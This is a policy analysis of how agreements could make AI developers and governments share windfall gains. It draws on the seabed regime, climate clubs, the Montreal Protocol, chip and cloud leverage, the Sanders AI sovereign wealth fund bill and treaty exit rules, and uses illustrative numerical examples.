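The seabed case shows most clearly why a sharing agreement shouldn't be judged by how many countries have joined it. The Convention has more than 170 parties, but the first commercial seabed mine may open under the law of a country that isn't one of them. The Metals Company also found a way around a sharing system by setting up a subsidiary in a country outside it. An AI company facing a national sharing law might try the same, although moving data centres and researchers is harder than registering a company.

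The 1994 compromise wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a smaller share from more of the likely winners can bring in more money. Suppose strict terms require the winner to share 13% of its profits, but only developers with a combined 30% chance of winning sign up. The expected share is then 3.9% of the winner's profits. If weaker terms require 6% and developers with a combined 70% chance sign up, the expected share is 4.2%. The danger is weakening the terms and still failing to attract the most likely winner, as happened with the United States.

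However, negotiators had more than 30 years between the 1994 agreement and the first application to mine commercially, and they may have far less time with AI. The first seabed miner also will not take all the nodules, so latecomers can still gain, whereas the winner of an AI race might leave little for others. Nobody owned the seabed when governments declared it common heritage, but companies own their AI models, so they would resist a similar claim much harder.

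The Moon Agreement most resembles broad statements that AI should benefit everyone, because its members agreed on the principle and put off deciding the amounts. That delay has done little harm because there is still no profit from the Moon to divide. But AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and they can see more clearly each year who would have to pay.

Indonesia's case is the most hopeful, because it got something without being rich or powerful. It controlled a virus strain that vaccine makers couldn't easily get elsewhere. Few of the countries most likely to miss out on AI's gains control anything comparable. Their citizens' writing has helped train AI models, but developers have already copied much of it from the internet, so withholding it now would give those countries little leverage.

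## Can access to chips, cloud services and markets bring outsiders in?

Access can probably bring in companies and countries that depend on imported chips or rented computers. It gives much less leverage over a developer with its own chips and a large home market, which may well be the most likely to build advanced AI first. Indonesia got vaccine makers to share by withholding virus samples that the companies couldn't easily get elsewhere. A group of countries could similarly deny or tax something that AI developers need until they promise to share their gains.

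Governments already use market access to enforce aviation safety standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the standards but can't ground an airline. But the United States can stop a country's airlines from flying to its airports if the country's regulators don't meet those standards, and other governments do much the same. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI safety rules this way.

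### When would an outsider give in?

An outsider has a reason to sign a sharing pledge if exclusion would cost it more than the pledge would. Suppose a developer's chance of winning is $p$ with access and $q$ without it. The windfall is worth $W$, the pledge takes a share $s$ of it, and exclusion also costs the developer $L$ in ordinary profits. It gains by signing if

$$(p - q)\,W + L > p\,s\,W$$

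The left side is the loss from exclusion and the right side is the expected cost of the pledge. The table uses invented figures, with a $1 trillion windfall and a 20% pledge.

| Developer | Chance with access | Chance without | Loss from exclusion, including ordinary profits | Expected cost of pledge | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that rents all its chips | 2% | 0.5% | $16 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
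| Strong laboratory that imports its chips | 20% | 8% | $140 billion | $40 billion | Yes |
| Favourite with its own chips | 40% | 37% | $60 billion | $80 billion | No |

The favourite refuses because it can do nearly as well without the bloc. It would sign if the pledge took less than 15%.

Denying chips is a stronger threat than denying sales, because it lowers the developer's chance of winning. If a bloc could only take away $30 billion of sales, any developer with more than a 15% chance of winning would refuse a 20% pledge, because the pledge's expected cost rises with that chance while the lost sales stay the same.

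The bloc also has to make its threat early, because a developer that already has advanced AI may be able to design its own chips or do without foreign customers.

### What climate clubs and the ozone treaty suggest

Economists have studied this kind of threat most closely for climate change. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so it does better by free riding on other countries' cuts. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates that in a world of ten equal countries acting alone, each would choose a carbon price a tenth as high as the best one for everybody. Voluntary treaties don't help much. In his simplest model, only groups of two or three countries hold together, because a member of a larger group does better by leaving.

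The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion from a review of real environmental treaties. According to Nordhaus's summary, very few treaties on global problems got countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and the successful ones included penalties outside the treaty's subject, such as limits on trade.

Nordhaus therefore proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. He simulated it for 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a tonne of carbon dioxide, every region joined with a tariff of about 2%. At $50, the club achieved more than 90% of the possible gains with a 5% tariff. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

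A climate club with a $100 carbon price fails for the same reason that the favourite to build advanced AI first refuses to sign an agreement to share its gains, which is that joining costs more than staying out. The cost of joining the club rises steeply with the carbon price, but the penalty for staying out doesn't.

By Nordhaus's estimates, with a $25 price, no tariff and the other rich countries already in the club, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off. About 70% of that difference comes from what the United States would gain by taxing the countries still outside, and about 30% from avoiding the tariff itself.

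Small tariffs can benefit the countries that impose them, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. Members of a club that withholds chips would lose money by punishing outsiders, so they would be more tempted to cheat than members of a club that imposes tariffs.

Sharing agreements also have a problem that Nordhaus deliberately avoided in his club. He assumed that members don't pay each other, because countries that can divide up gains can always rearrange the split. If three regions share 300 units equally, two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80, and somebody can upset that deal in the same way. A sharing pledge can't make the same assumption, because its purpose is to divide up gains. A formula that is hard to reopen, such as the Windfall Clause's brackets or an equal payment to every person, would leave less to fight over.

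The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known success. Its members agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989. Later rules also covered exports to non-members and products such as refrigerators. Non-members that showed they were following the rules could be exempted from the restrictions. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

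Countries had reasons besides trade limits to join the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies found substitutes quickly, and phasing out CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancers it prevented. China and India stayed out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to help poorer members pay for the change, so trade limits alone might not have persuaded them. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### Advanced chips

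A few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the supply chain's value.

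Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, on security grounds. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chip-making machines, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced ones to China. But in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, then a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. By late 2026 Washington was tightening its rules again.

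The H200 arrangement is an example of charging for access, but the charge is based on the chip's price, regardless of what the buyer later earns with it, and the money goes to the US Treasury.

For a threat to cut off access to work, the outsider must also still have that access. The United States already withholds its best chips from Chinese laboratories, so it could use chips to win a sharing pledge from China only by offering to sell them again. American officials would then have to decide whether a promise of money was worth giving up the military advantage they think the ban protects.

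Smuggling weakens the threat, though people disagree about how much. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found it relatively small. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, called it large-scale and warned that it would continue if the United States dropped most controls on other countries. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. That is tiny compared with Nvidia's sales, but it includes only what the prosecutors found.

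Another way for China to get around the ban is to make its own chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful, so China still loses a lot from the ban.

Export controls don't limit American companies' access to chips, including that of Alphabet, the most likely winner among developers that haven't pledged to share their gains. Alphabet designs its own chips, but TSMC makes them, so Taiwan could in theory refuse to make more until Alphabet signed a pledge. Taiwan would be very unlikely to try, because it relies on the United States for its defence. The US government could instead require a pledge from any company buying large numbers of chips in the United States. Belfield suggests a similar domestic condition for safety rules, but a government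 willing to impose one for sharing gains could simply tax the company.

### Cloud services

Many developers rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which can cut off a customer within a day. The threat of losing access lasts as long as the developer keeps renting, whereas nobody can take back a chip that a developer already owns.

Trager and colleagues suggest that governments license the operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 top chips and forbid them to serve unlicensed AI developers. A government could also require anyone who wants to rent, say, 10,000 chips for several months to pledge to share the gains from the AI they build.

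This would work best on new companies. A start-up that improved one of Alibaba's open models might never have faced public pressure to share its gains, but it would still have to rent chips, so its founders would probably sign.

Restricting cloud services would not reach companies that own their data centres, which include Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A customer could also split its work among several hosts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that separate groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large training run. The three biggest hosts have not pledged to share their own gains, and they have no obvious reason to demand a pledge from customers unless a government requires it.

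### Consumer markets

The European Union has the most developed powers of this kind. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, and to make it withdraw a model from the market. But the Act's duties concern safety, documentation and copyright, and the EU would need a new law to demand a share of a company's profits.

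Even with such a law, the EU's market might not be big enough to make a winner sign. The EU produces about a sixth of the world's output, so suppose a winner earned a sixth of its profits there. Under the illustrative brackets of the Windfall Clause, a firm whose profits equal 5% of world output owes about 16% of them, which is roughly what it would lose by leaving the EU. A firm at 20% of world output owes about 34%, so leaving would be much cheaper than signing. In theory, a bloc that accounted for half the firm's profits would always have enough leverage, because the clause never takes more than half.

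Europe would also hurt itself by banning the best AI. Its hospitals and manufacturers would have to use worse systems than their competitors, and voters might not put up with that for long. An extra tax on companies that hadn't signed would be easier to keep in place.

If Europe required companies to share their AI gains in return for market access, the rule could apply to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell heavily there. It would not cover a hedge fund that used advanced AI only to trade, and it would do little about an open model that people had already downloaded.

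The AI Act also exempts systems built only for military, defence or national-security purposes. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), other countries' laws contain similar exemptions, and governments often do not publish the rules they apply instead.

| Lever | Who controls it | Whom it could reach | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
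| Advanced chips | United States, Taiwan | Countries and companies that import chips | American companies, the US government |
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Countries building their own chip industry | Anyone who can buy finished chips |
| Cloud services | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Start-ups and laboratories that rent | Owners of data centres, volunteer networks |
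| Consumer markets | The EU and other large economies | Companies that sell AI abroad | Armies, traders who keep AI to themselves |

### Proposals that tie access to membership

Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies, that meet minimum safety standards. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Governments usually struggle to agree on punishing a rule-breaker, but here the punishment would be automatic unless they acted to stop it. The scheme could unravel if a country with a large market left.

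The proposed organisation, or a separate one, would also help spread the benefits of safe AI. But certification depends on safety, so a country could be certified even if its companies shared none of their earnings.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries agree not to export nuclear material to states without international safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be following its safety rules. To enforce this, they would give each chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. The restrictions would apply to less than 1% of high-end chips, so they wouldn't affect ordinary electronics. Belfield also wants the agency to promote benefit-sharing, but countries would qualify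 for chips by meeting the safety rules alone.

Chips for Peace comes closest to making access depend on sharing. Cullen O'Keefe, who also led the work on the Windfall Clause, proposes that member countries regulate dangerous AI, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop non-members from undercutting them. The countries that gain most would have to contribute to programmes for the others, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and advanced models.

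The proposal is vague about amounts. O'Keefe lists cheap access to AI models, computing capacity, training and cash as possible benefits, and thinks the receiving countries should help decide. He warns that a country could accept chips or model weights and then leave the agreement. Cash doesn't carry the same danger, because a country that left with the money couldn't use it to copy the model.

Most other proposals are only about safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews plans published since 2023 and leaves out global inequality because the plans don't directly address it.

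Adding a sharing term to a safety agreement would make membership more attractive to poorer countries but more expensive for the likely winners. O'Keefe treats the term partly as payment for accepting the rules. If China would sign a safety treaty but not one that also took a fifth of its AI profits, insisting on both could lose the safety treaty. Separate agreements may therefore be wiser, although they would leave negotiators with less to bargain with.

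Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Chip counts can't show whether a company has paid what it owes, so accountants would have to check that. But the counts could show which companies had enough computing power to build advanced AI first, and so whose signatures mattered most.

### Would the leverage last?

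Every restriction gives outsiders a reason to find a substitute. China has invested heavily in its own chips since 2022, and its laboratories are only months behind despite four years of controls. Belfield replies that a fully independent Chinese supply chain is years, if not decades, away. A few years might be enough if advanced AI arrives around 2030, as forecasters on Metaculus expect.

A country could also sign a pledge in order to get chips, then break it once it no longer needed them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that countries could put valuable assets into escrow with a third party, which would hand them over if the owner broke the agreement. That might deter a moderately successful country, but one with overwhelming AI could probably afford to lose the assets.

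Retaliation is a more immediate problem. Nordhaus's simulations assume that outsiders don't retaliate, but in practice they do. In June 2025 Canada was about to collect a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Trump broke off trade talks, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. A European levy on Alphabet would probably provoke a similar response. The EU is much larger than Canada and could hold out longer, especially if Britain, Japan and South Korea imposed the same levy on the same day.

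Trade law is another obstacle, because World Trade Organization rules generally require countries to treat each other's goods equally. Governments can claim an exception for national security, as the United States does for chips, but a rival's refusal to give away its profits is hard to present as a security threat. Nordhaus thought his climate tariffs would need an amendment to trade law that allowed them and banned retaliation. He also warned that countries shouldn't use this approach "for every worthy initiative", since open trade has done much to raise living standards. A tax on all large AI companies, with a discount for any that signed a pledge, might be easier to defend because domestic companies would face it too.

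### Would the club share its own gains?

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the chips, but none is known to have pledged to share AI profits, so they would be demanding a promise they hadn't made themselves. If one of their own companies built advanced AI first, the restrictions would have bound everybody except that company.

Countries that host large numbers of imported chips could also become winners that never promised to share their gains. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building big data centres with American partners. Carnegie recommends using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states". Those deals could include a pledge to share gains from AI, and the Gulf states would give up little by making it now.

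But American strategists mostly have other terms in mind. CNAS (2025) recommends safeguards in the Gulf partnerships so that neither country overtakes the American lead in computing power. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists securing that lead as one of the two main purposes of sharing benefits, on the grounds that a country well ahead of its rivals has room to slow down for safety work. Outsiders could reasonably suspect that a sharing club was offering them benefits in exchange for staying behind.

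Belfield concedes that his agreement might be criticized, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He replies that current controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would at least give it a way to get them back. That is a fair point about China, but it is less reassuring for a country like Kenya. If Washington offered Kenyans cheap AI on condition that they bought no Chinese chips, Kenya would be joining an alliance without gaining any claim on American companies' earnings.

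The suspicion would be weaker if members accepted the sharing terms before asking others to. If the United States joined first and applied the terms to every company based there, Alphabet would be covered without anyone having to withhold chips from it.

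## What would it take to cover every possible winner?

Covering every possible winner would take an agreement between at least the United States and China, with each government making its country's companies and its own projects pay. Voluntary pledges or a law in a single country would be easier, but pledges would miss any developer that refused to sign, and a national law would miss developers abroad.

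### Getting everyone to sign

Some developers may be willing to share their gains only if others commit to it too. An assurance clause is meant for these developers, because it makes a pledge take effect only once a stated set of other developers has signed.

Suppose developers A, B, C, D and E have a 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% chance of building advanced AI first, and campaigners ask each to pledge a fifth of any windfall. A refuses whatever the terms. B and C will pledge a fifth only if at least four of the five developers do, and neither can be sure the other will. D and E will accept any terms.

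| Type of pledge | Who ends up owing | Share owed | Coverage | Average share of the windfall given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | D and E | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Starts only if all five sign | Nobody | – | 0% | 0% |
| Starts once four sign | B, C, D and E | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Rises by 5 points with each signature after the first | B, C, D and E | 15% | 70% | 10.5% |

The unconditional pledge protects the public from the first day, but it deters B and C. If all five must sign, A's refusal cancels the promises of four willing developers. Bova and colleagues modelled this version of the Windfall Clause, which has the advantage that A can't benefit from its rivals' promises without making one. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty illustrates the risk. It opened for signature in 1996 and needs 44 named countries to ratify it, but in 2025 it still hadn't taken effect, partly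 because the United States and China hadn't ratified it.

A threshold of four brings in B and C, though A now free-rides. Because the pledge lapses if any of the four leaves, each has a reason to stay, but each can also use the threat of leaving to bargain. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if it was ratified by rich countries that produced 55% of that group's emissions. After the United States rejected it in 2001, it couldn't take effect without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had backed Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

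The threshold should also depend on coverage rather than the number of signatures. The Paris climate agreement had to be ratified by at least 55 countries producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, and it took effect within a year. An AI pledge could take effect once its signatories owned, say, 60% of the computing power used to train leading models.

With a rising pledge, the early signatories risk little and the holdout has more influence. If A joined, the average share of the windfall given away would rise from 10.5% to 20%. A's own promise would account for 6 points of that increase, and the other 3.5 would come from the higher rate its rivals would then owe. But investors would have to guess how many rivals might sign before they could work out what a developer would owe.

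None of these designs reaches a start-up that doesn't exist yet. They don't reach a government either, unless it chooses to sign.

### Why large agreements are hard to hold together

There is no world government to force countries to keep their promises, so Scott Barrett, the economist whose review of treaties Nordhaus cites, looked for agreements that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. His theoretical model in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) showed that such agreements can include many countries only when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve separately. When cooperation would achieve a lot more, only a few countries stay in.

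A simplified version shows why. Ten identical countries can each spend $10 billion on cutting pollution, and each country's effort gives all ten countries $4 billion in benefits. No country acts alone, because it would pay $10 billion to get $4 billion. If three countries act together, each gets $12 billion and comes out $2 billion ahead. If one of them left, the other two would get only $8 billion each and would stop, so all three stay. But a fourth country already gets $12 billion for nothing. If it joined, it would get $16 billion and pay $10 billion, leaving it with only $6 billion, so it stays out.

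| | Large gains | Small gains |
|---|---|---|
| What each country gets from one country's effort | $4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Total gain if all ten take part | $300 billion | $20 billion |
| Members in a stable agreement | 3 | 9 |
| Total gain it achieves | $90 billion | $18 billion |

A group of $k$ members is worth joining only if $k \times b \ge c$, where $b$ is the benefit each member's effort brings to every country and $c$ is the cost of that effort. The stable size is the smallest $k$ that meets this condition. When $b$ is larger, fewer members are enough, and everyone else can free ride.

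A sharing agreement can avoid some free-riding because its fund can refuse to pay countries that haven't joined, whereas a pollution treaty can't stop them from breathing cleaner air. The benefits of a safer race to build advanced AI are harder to withhold.

A small agreement may also be enough for AI, though three countries can't do much about the climate. Metaculus's June forecast gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet a combined 81% chance of building advanced AI first. But Barrett assumes that countries are all alike, whereas the AI developers most likely to win have the most reason to stay out of an agreement.

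### Making companies pay by law

A government can tax a company without its consent, and the United States already has a federal corporate tax rate of 21%. If a winner's profits equalled 5% of world output and it reported all of them in the United States, it would owe about $2.8 trillion a year in federal tax, based on the 2060 forecast that O'Keefe and colleagues used. It would owe about $2.2 trillion under the Windfall Clause. The main thing the clause adds is that its money can go anywhere in the world.

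Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a more drastic proposal in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each large AI company to issue new shares to the government until the government owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Sanders thinks the shares would be worth nearly $7 trillion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Each year the fund could pay out 5% of its value, or more than $1,000 per American.

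The bill handles several weaknesses of voluntary pledges well:

- **New companies.** A start-up would owe half its shares soon after its AI receipts passed $200 million, long before it could earn a windfall.
- **Dilution.** Whenever a company issued more shares, even to its staff, it would have to give the fund the same number. Founders couldn't shrink the public's portion by selling new stock.
- **Mixed businesses.** Alphabet would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. Deciding which part Google's search engine belongs to would be difficult.
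- **Moving abroad.** A company that moved its legal home would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a good part of its business stayed in the United States. The exception is a company that does substantial business in its new home.
- **Open models.** The tax would reach American cloud companies and chip makers that profit from a free model, although a law firm that used the model to replace its staff would owe only ordinary taxes.

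A board of seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and appoint representatives to company boards. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

### Objections to the bill

The fund might have no cash to pay out. It couldn't sell its shares, so payments would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders conceded to reporters that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). This matters less if a company makes the kind of windfall that sharing pledges are designed for, because it could easily pay dividends, and the government could use its half of the votes to push for them.

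Critics also expect the tax to drive companies out of the country. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) quotes one analyst calling the idea "nutty". The rules on moving abroad address part of this objection, but researchers could still quit and found a new company in London or Abu Dhabi. Existing companies would probably also sue, arguing that the government was seizing their property.

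The 50% public stake in AI giants that Bernie Sanders calls for is unusually large. Norway's fund, which he holds up as a model, owns at most 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, an AFP report.

The bill could also leave people outside the United States worse off. Because the government's shares would be newly issued, every existing shareholder's percentage would halve. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% would become 13%, and the 5% in Anthropic's fund would become 2.5%. The foundation and Anthropic's fund can spend money anywhere, while the government's fund would support the living standards of people in the United States.

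Congress could send some of the fund's payout abroad. A tenth of the first-year payout would be about $35 billion, a little over half of what the United States gave in foreign aid in 2024. But the closure of USAID shows how easily such payments could stop.

### Will it pass?

Sanders's bill probably won't become law in its current form. By August 2026 it had one sponsor and had gone no further than the Senate Finance Committee (BillTrack50, 2026), and AFP gave it virtually no chance of passing. Democrats then won both chambers in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders will have to reintroduce this one in January, and overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

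A smaller public stake has better prospects. President Trump has talked about giving Americans shares in AI companies, and AFP, citing Semafor, reports that his officials disagree about how to do it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a levy on AI firms to help workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested taxes on AI companies as one way to pay for a universal basic income.

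OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to support a law like this, because it would make Alphabet and Meta pay too.

### Where a national law stops

American law can't do much about a winner in China. The bill's definition covers "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI receipts, but Congress couldn't easily make Moonshot hand half its shares to the US Treasury. It could tax Moonshot's American sales, which might be a small part of the gains.

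The bill also does not require the American government to share what it gains from its own AI projects or from a laboratory it takes over.

All of this also assumes the government can still make the company obey. Sanders told reporters that companies' election spending against their opponents already gets in the way of his talks with AI executives. A company with advanced AI could have better lawyers and lobbyists than any government department, and the army might depend on its systems. Taking shares early helps because the public would already own half the company when the windfall arrived, whereas a tax on profits has to be collected when the company is strongest.

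### What a treaty would have to contain

A treaty could fill the gaps that national laws leave. Each government would promise to collect a share from every company in its territory, including those that had promised nothing, and to pay a share of what its own projects earned. No government is known to have proposed such a treaty, so its terms have to be drawn from agreements on other subjects.

The most difficult term is the formula for payments. A share of profits would work for Alibaba or Alphabet, but not for an army, which makes no profit. One answer is to charge governments according to national output. Suppose each member owed 5%, a rate invented for this example, of its output above what 3% annual growth would have produced. The American economy, now about $30 trillion, would reach about $40 trillion after ten years of such growth. If AI took it to $60 trillion instead, the United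 States would owe about $1 trillion a year, or roughly $125 for every person in the world.

This formula would also count gains that thousands of businesses made from an open model, because those gains add to national output even if no single company earns a windfall. Governments compile their own statistics and could understate their output, though inspectors could compare the figures with electricity use and trade. Military power hardly shows up in output, so a state that used advanced AI mainly to dominate its rivals might owe very little.

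Governments already have some practice at measuring company profits together. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax everywhere. If a company's home country charges less, other countries where it operates can collect the difference. An AI agreement could use the same rule to collect from a winner whose government hadn't joined. But such a rule can fail. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from the minimum tax after Congress threatened to retaliate.

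Collecting from governments is even harder. The United Nations bases its members' dues largely on national income, and the United States has fallen more than $1 billion behind.

### How countries would join and leave

Recent draft AI treaties aim to limit dangerous AI, but they had to settle the same questions about membership. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They would be the first members of its governing council, which other powerful countries could join later. Ordinary membership would be open to every country. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction countries that didn't join.

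Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A sharing treaty between the two would therefore cover most likely winners at first but would soon need other members.

A council of only the United States and China could make decisions quickly, which matters in an emergency. But those two countries would also be the most likely to owe money under a sharing formula, and they could agree to owe less. Countries that expected to receive the money would need a say over changes to the formula.

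Late entry would need stricter rules too. Most countries have no leading developer, so they would owe little and could join at any time. But a country with a strong AI industry might wait to see who won, then stay out to keep all the gains if its own company had won, or join to collect a share if it had lost. The treaty could set an early deadline for such countries and pay late joiners less.

The two kinds of treaty differ most in their exit rules. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken, so members could respond if an outsider started catching up. About seven in ten agreements in a sample of 86 have longer notice periods.

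If a sharing treaty let members leave within four months, the winner could avoid sharing. A government that saw in January that its laboratory was close to advanced AI could be out by May, before the windfall arrived. The duty to pay should therefore continue after a member leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty has a similar rule, which protects existing investments in energy projects for 20 years after a country withdraws.

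Drafters could also leave out any right to withdraw. As Finke explains, treaty law generally doesn't let a country leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. The winner could still argue that advanced AI had fundamentally changed the circumstances. That argument works only for changes the parties didn't foresee, so the text should describe the windfall. However, fewer governments will sign if the exit rules are stricter.

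### How likely is a treaty?

An agreement that covers every possible winner is unlikely to exist before advanced AI does. In June 2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Another Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025, forecasters put the chance at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040.

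Six months earlier, 19 forecasters gave much higher chances of 35%, 59% and 71% on a very similar question. The wording differed slightly and the group was small, so the gap may be due more to who was forecasting than to any change in the world. The chance of a treaty that also shared the gains should be lower than any of these figures, since countries would have to agree to more.

Relations between the two countries in late 2026 fit the lower forecasts. Their new dialogue is supposed to cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). But a planned system for warning each other of serious AI incidents wasn't yet working in mid-November, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (VOA, 2026). That month the United States and nine partners, not including China,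 signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They didn't put the agreement in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. If the two leaders won't yet write down a principle that costs neither of them money, a binding promise to pay other countries is a long way off.

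### Who is covered by which route?

| Winner | Voluntary pledges | American law like the Sanders bill | US–China treaty with national enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a pledge (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Yes, as far as the pledge goes | Yes, but only for people in the United States | Yes |
| American company without one (Alphabet) | Only if it signs | Yes, but only for people in the United States | Yes |
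| Chinese company | Only if it signs | No, apart from taxes on American sales | Yes, if Beijing enforces it |
| American or Chinese state programme | Only if the state makes a pledge | No | Yes, if the formula counts more than profits |
| Open project | Only through hosts that sign | Partly, through American hosts and chip makers | Partly, through taxes or national output |

A French or Emirati winner would escape the treaty until its government joined.

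The treaty would cover the most winners but is the least likely to happen. In the earlier example, where a state was three times as likely as a company to concentrate the gains, Alphabet accounted for 28% of concentrated outcomes and all the uncommitted actors together for 59%. If campaigners had a 20% chance of persuading Alphabet to sign and a 10% chance of getting a treaty in time, trying to persuade Alphabet would add 5.6 percentage points to coverage on average, and trying for the treaty would add at most 5.9.

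A promise from Alphabet and a treaty come out about equal only because 10% is a generous estimate of the treaty's chance. If that chance were 3%, the treaty would add less than 2 points. If governments were no more likely than companies to concentrate the gains, Alphabet's promise would add nearly 7 points and a treaty with a 10% chance about 5. Persuading Alphabet is also a much smaller job, since the decision rests mainly with its two founders.

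Covering the few companies most likely to win is therefore the better use of the next year or two, but it leaves out a government that wins. Negotiations with governments are slow and will get harder once one side thinks it is about to win, so work on a treaty would have to start before the last company had signed.
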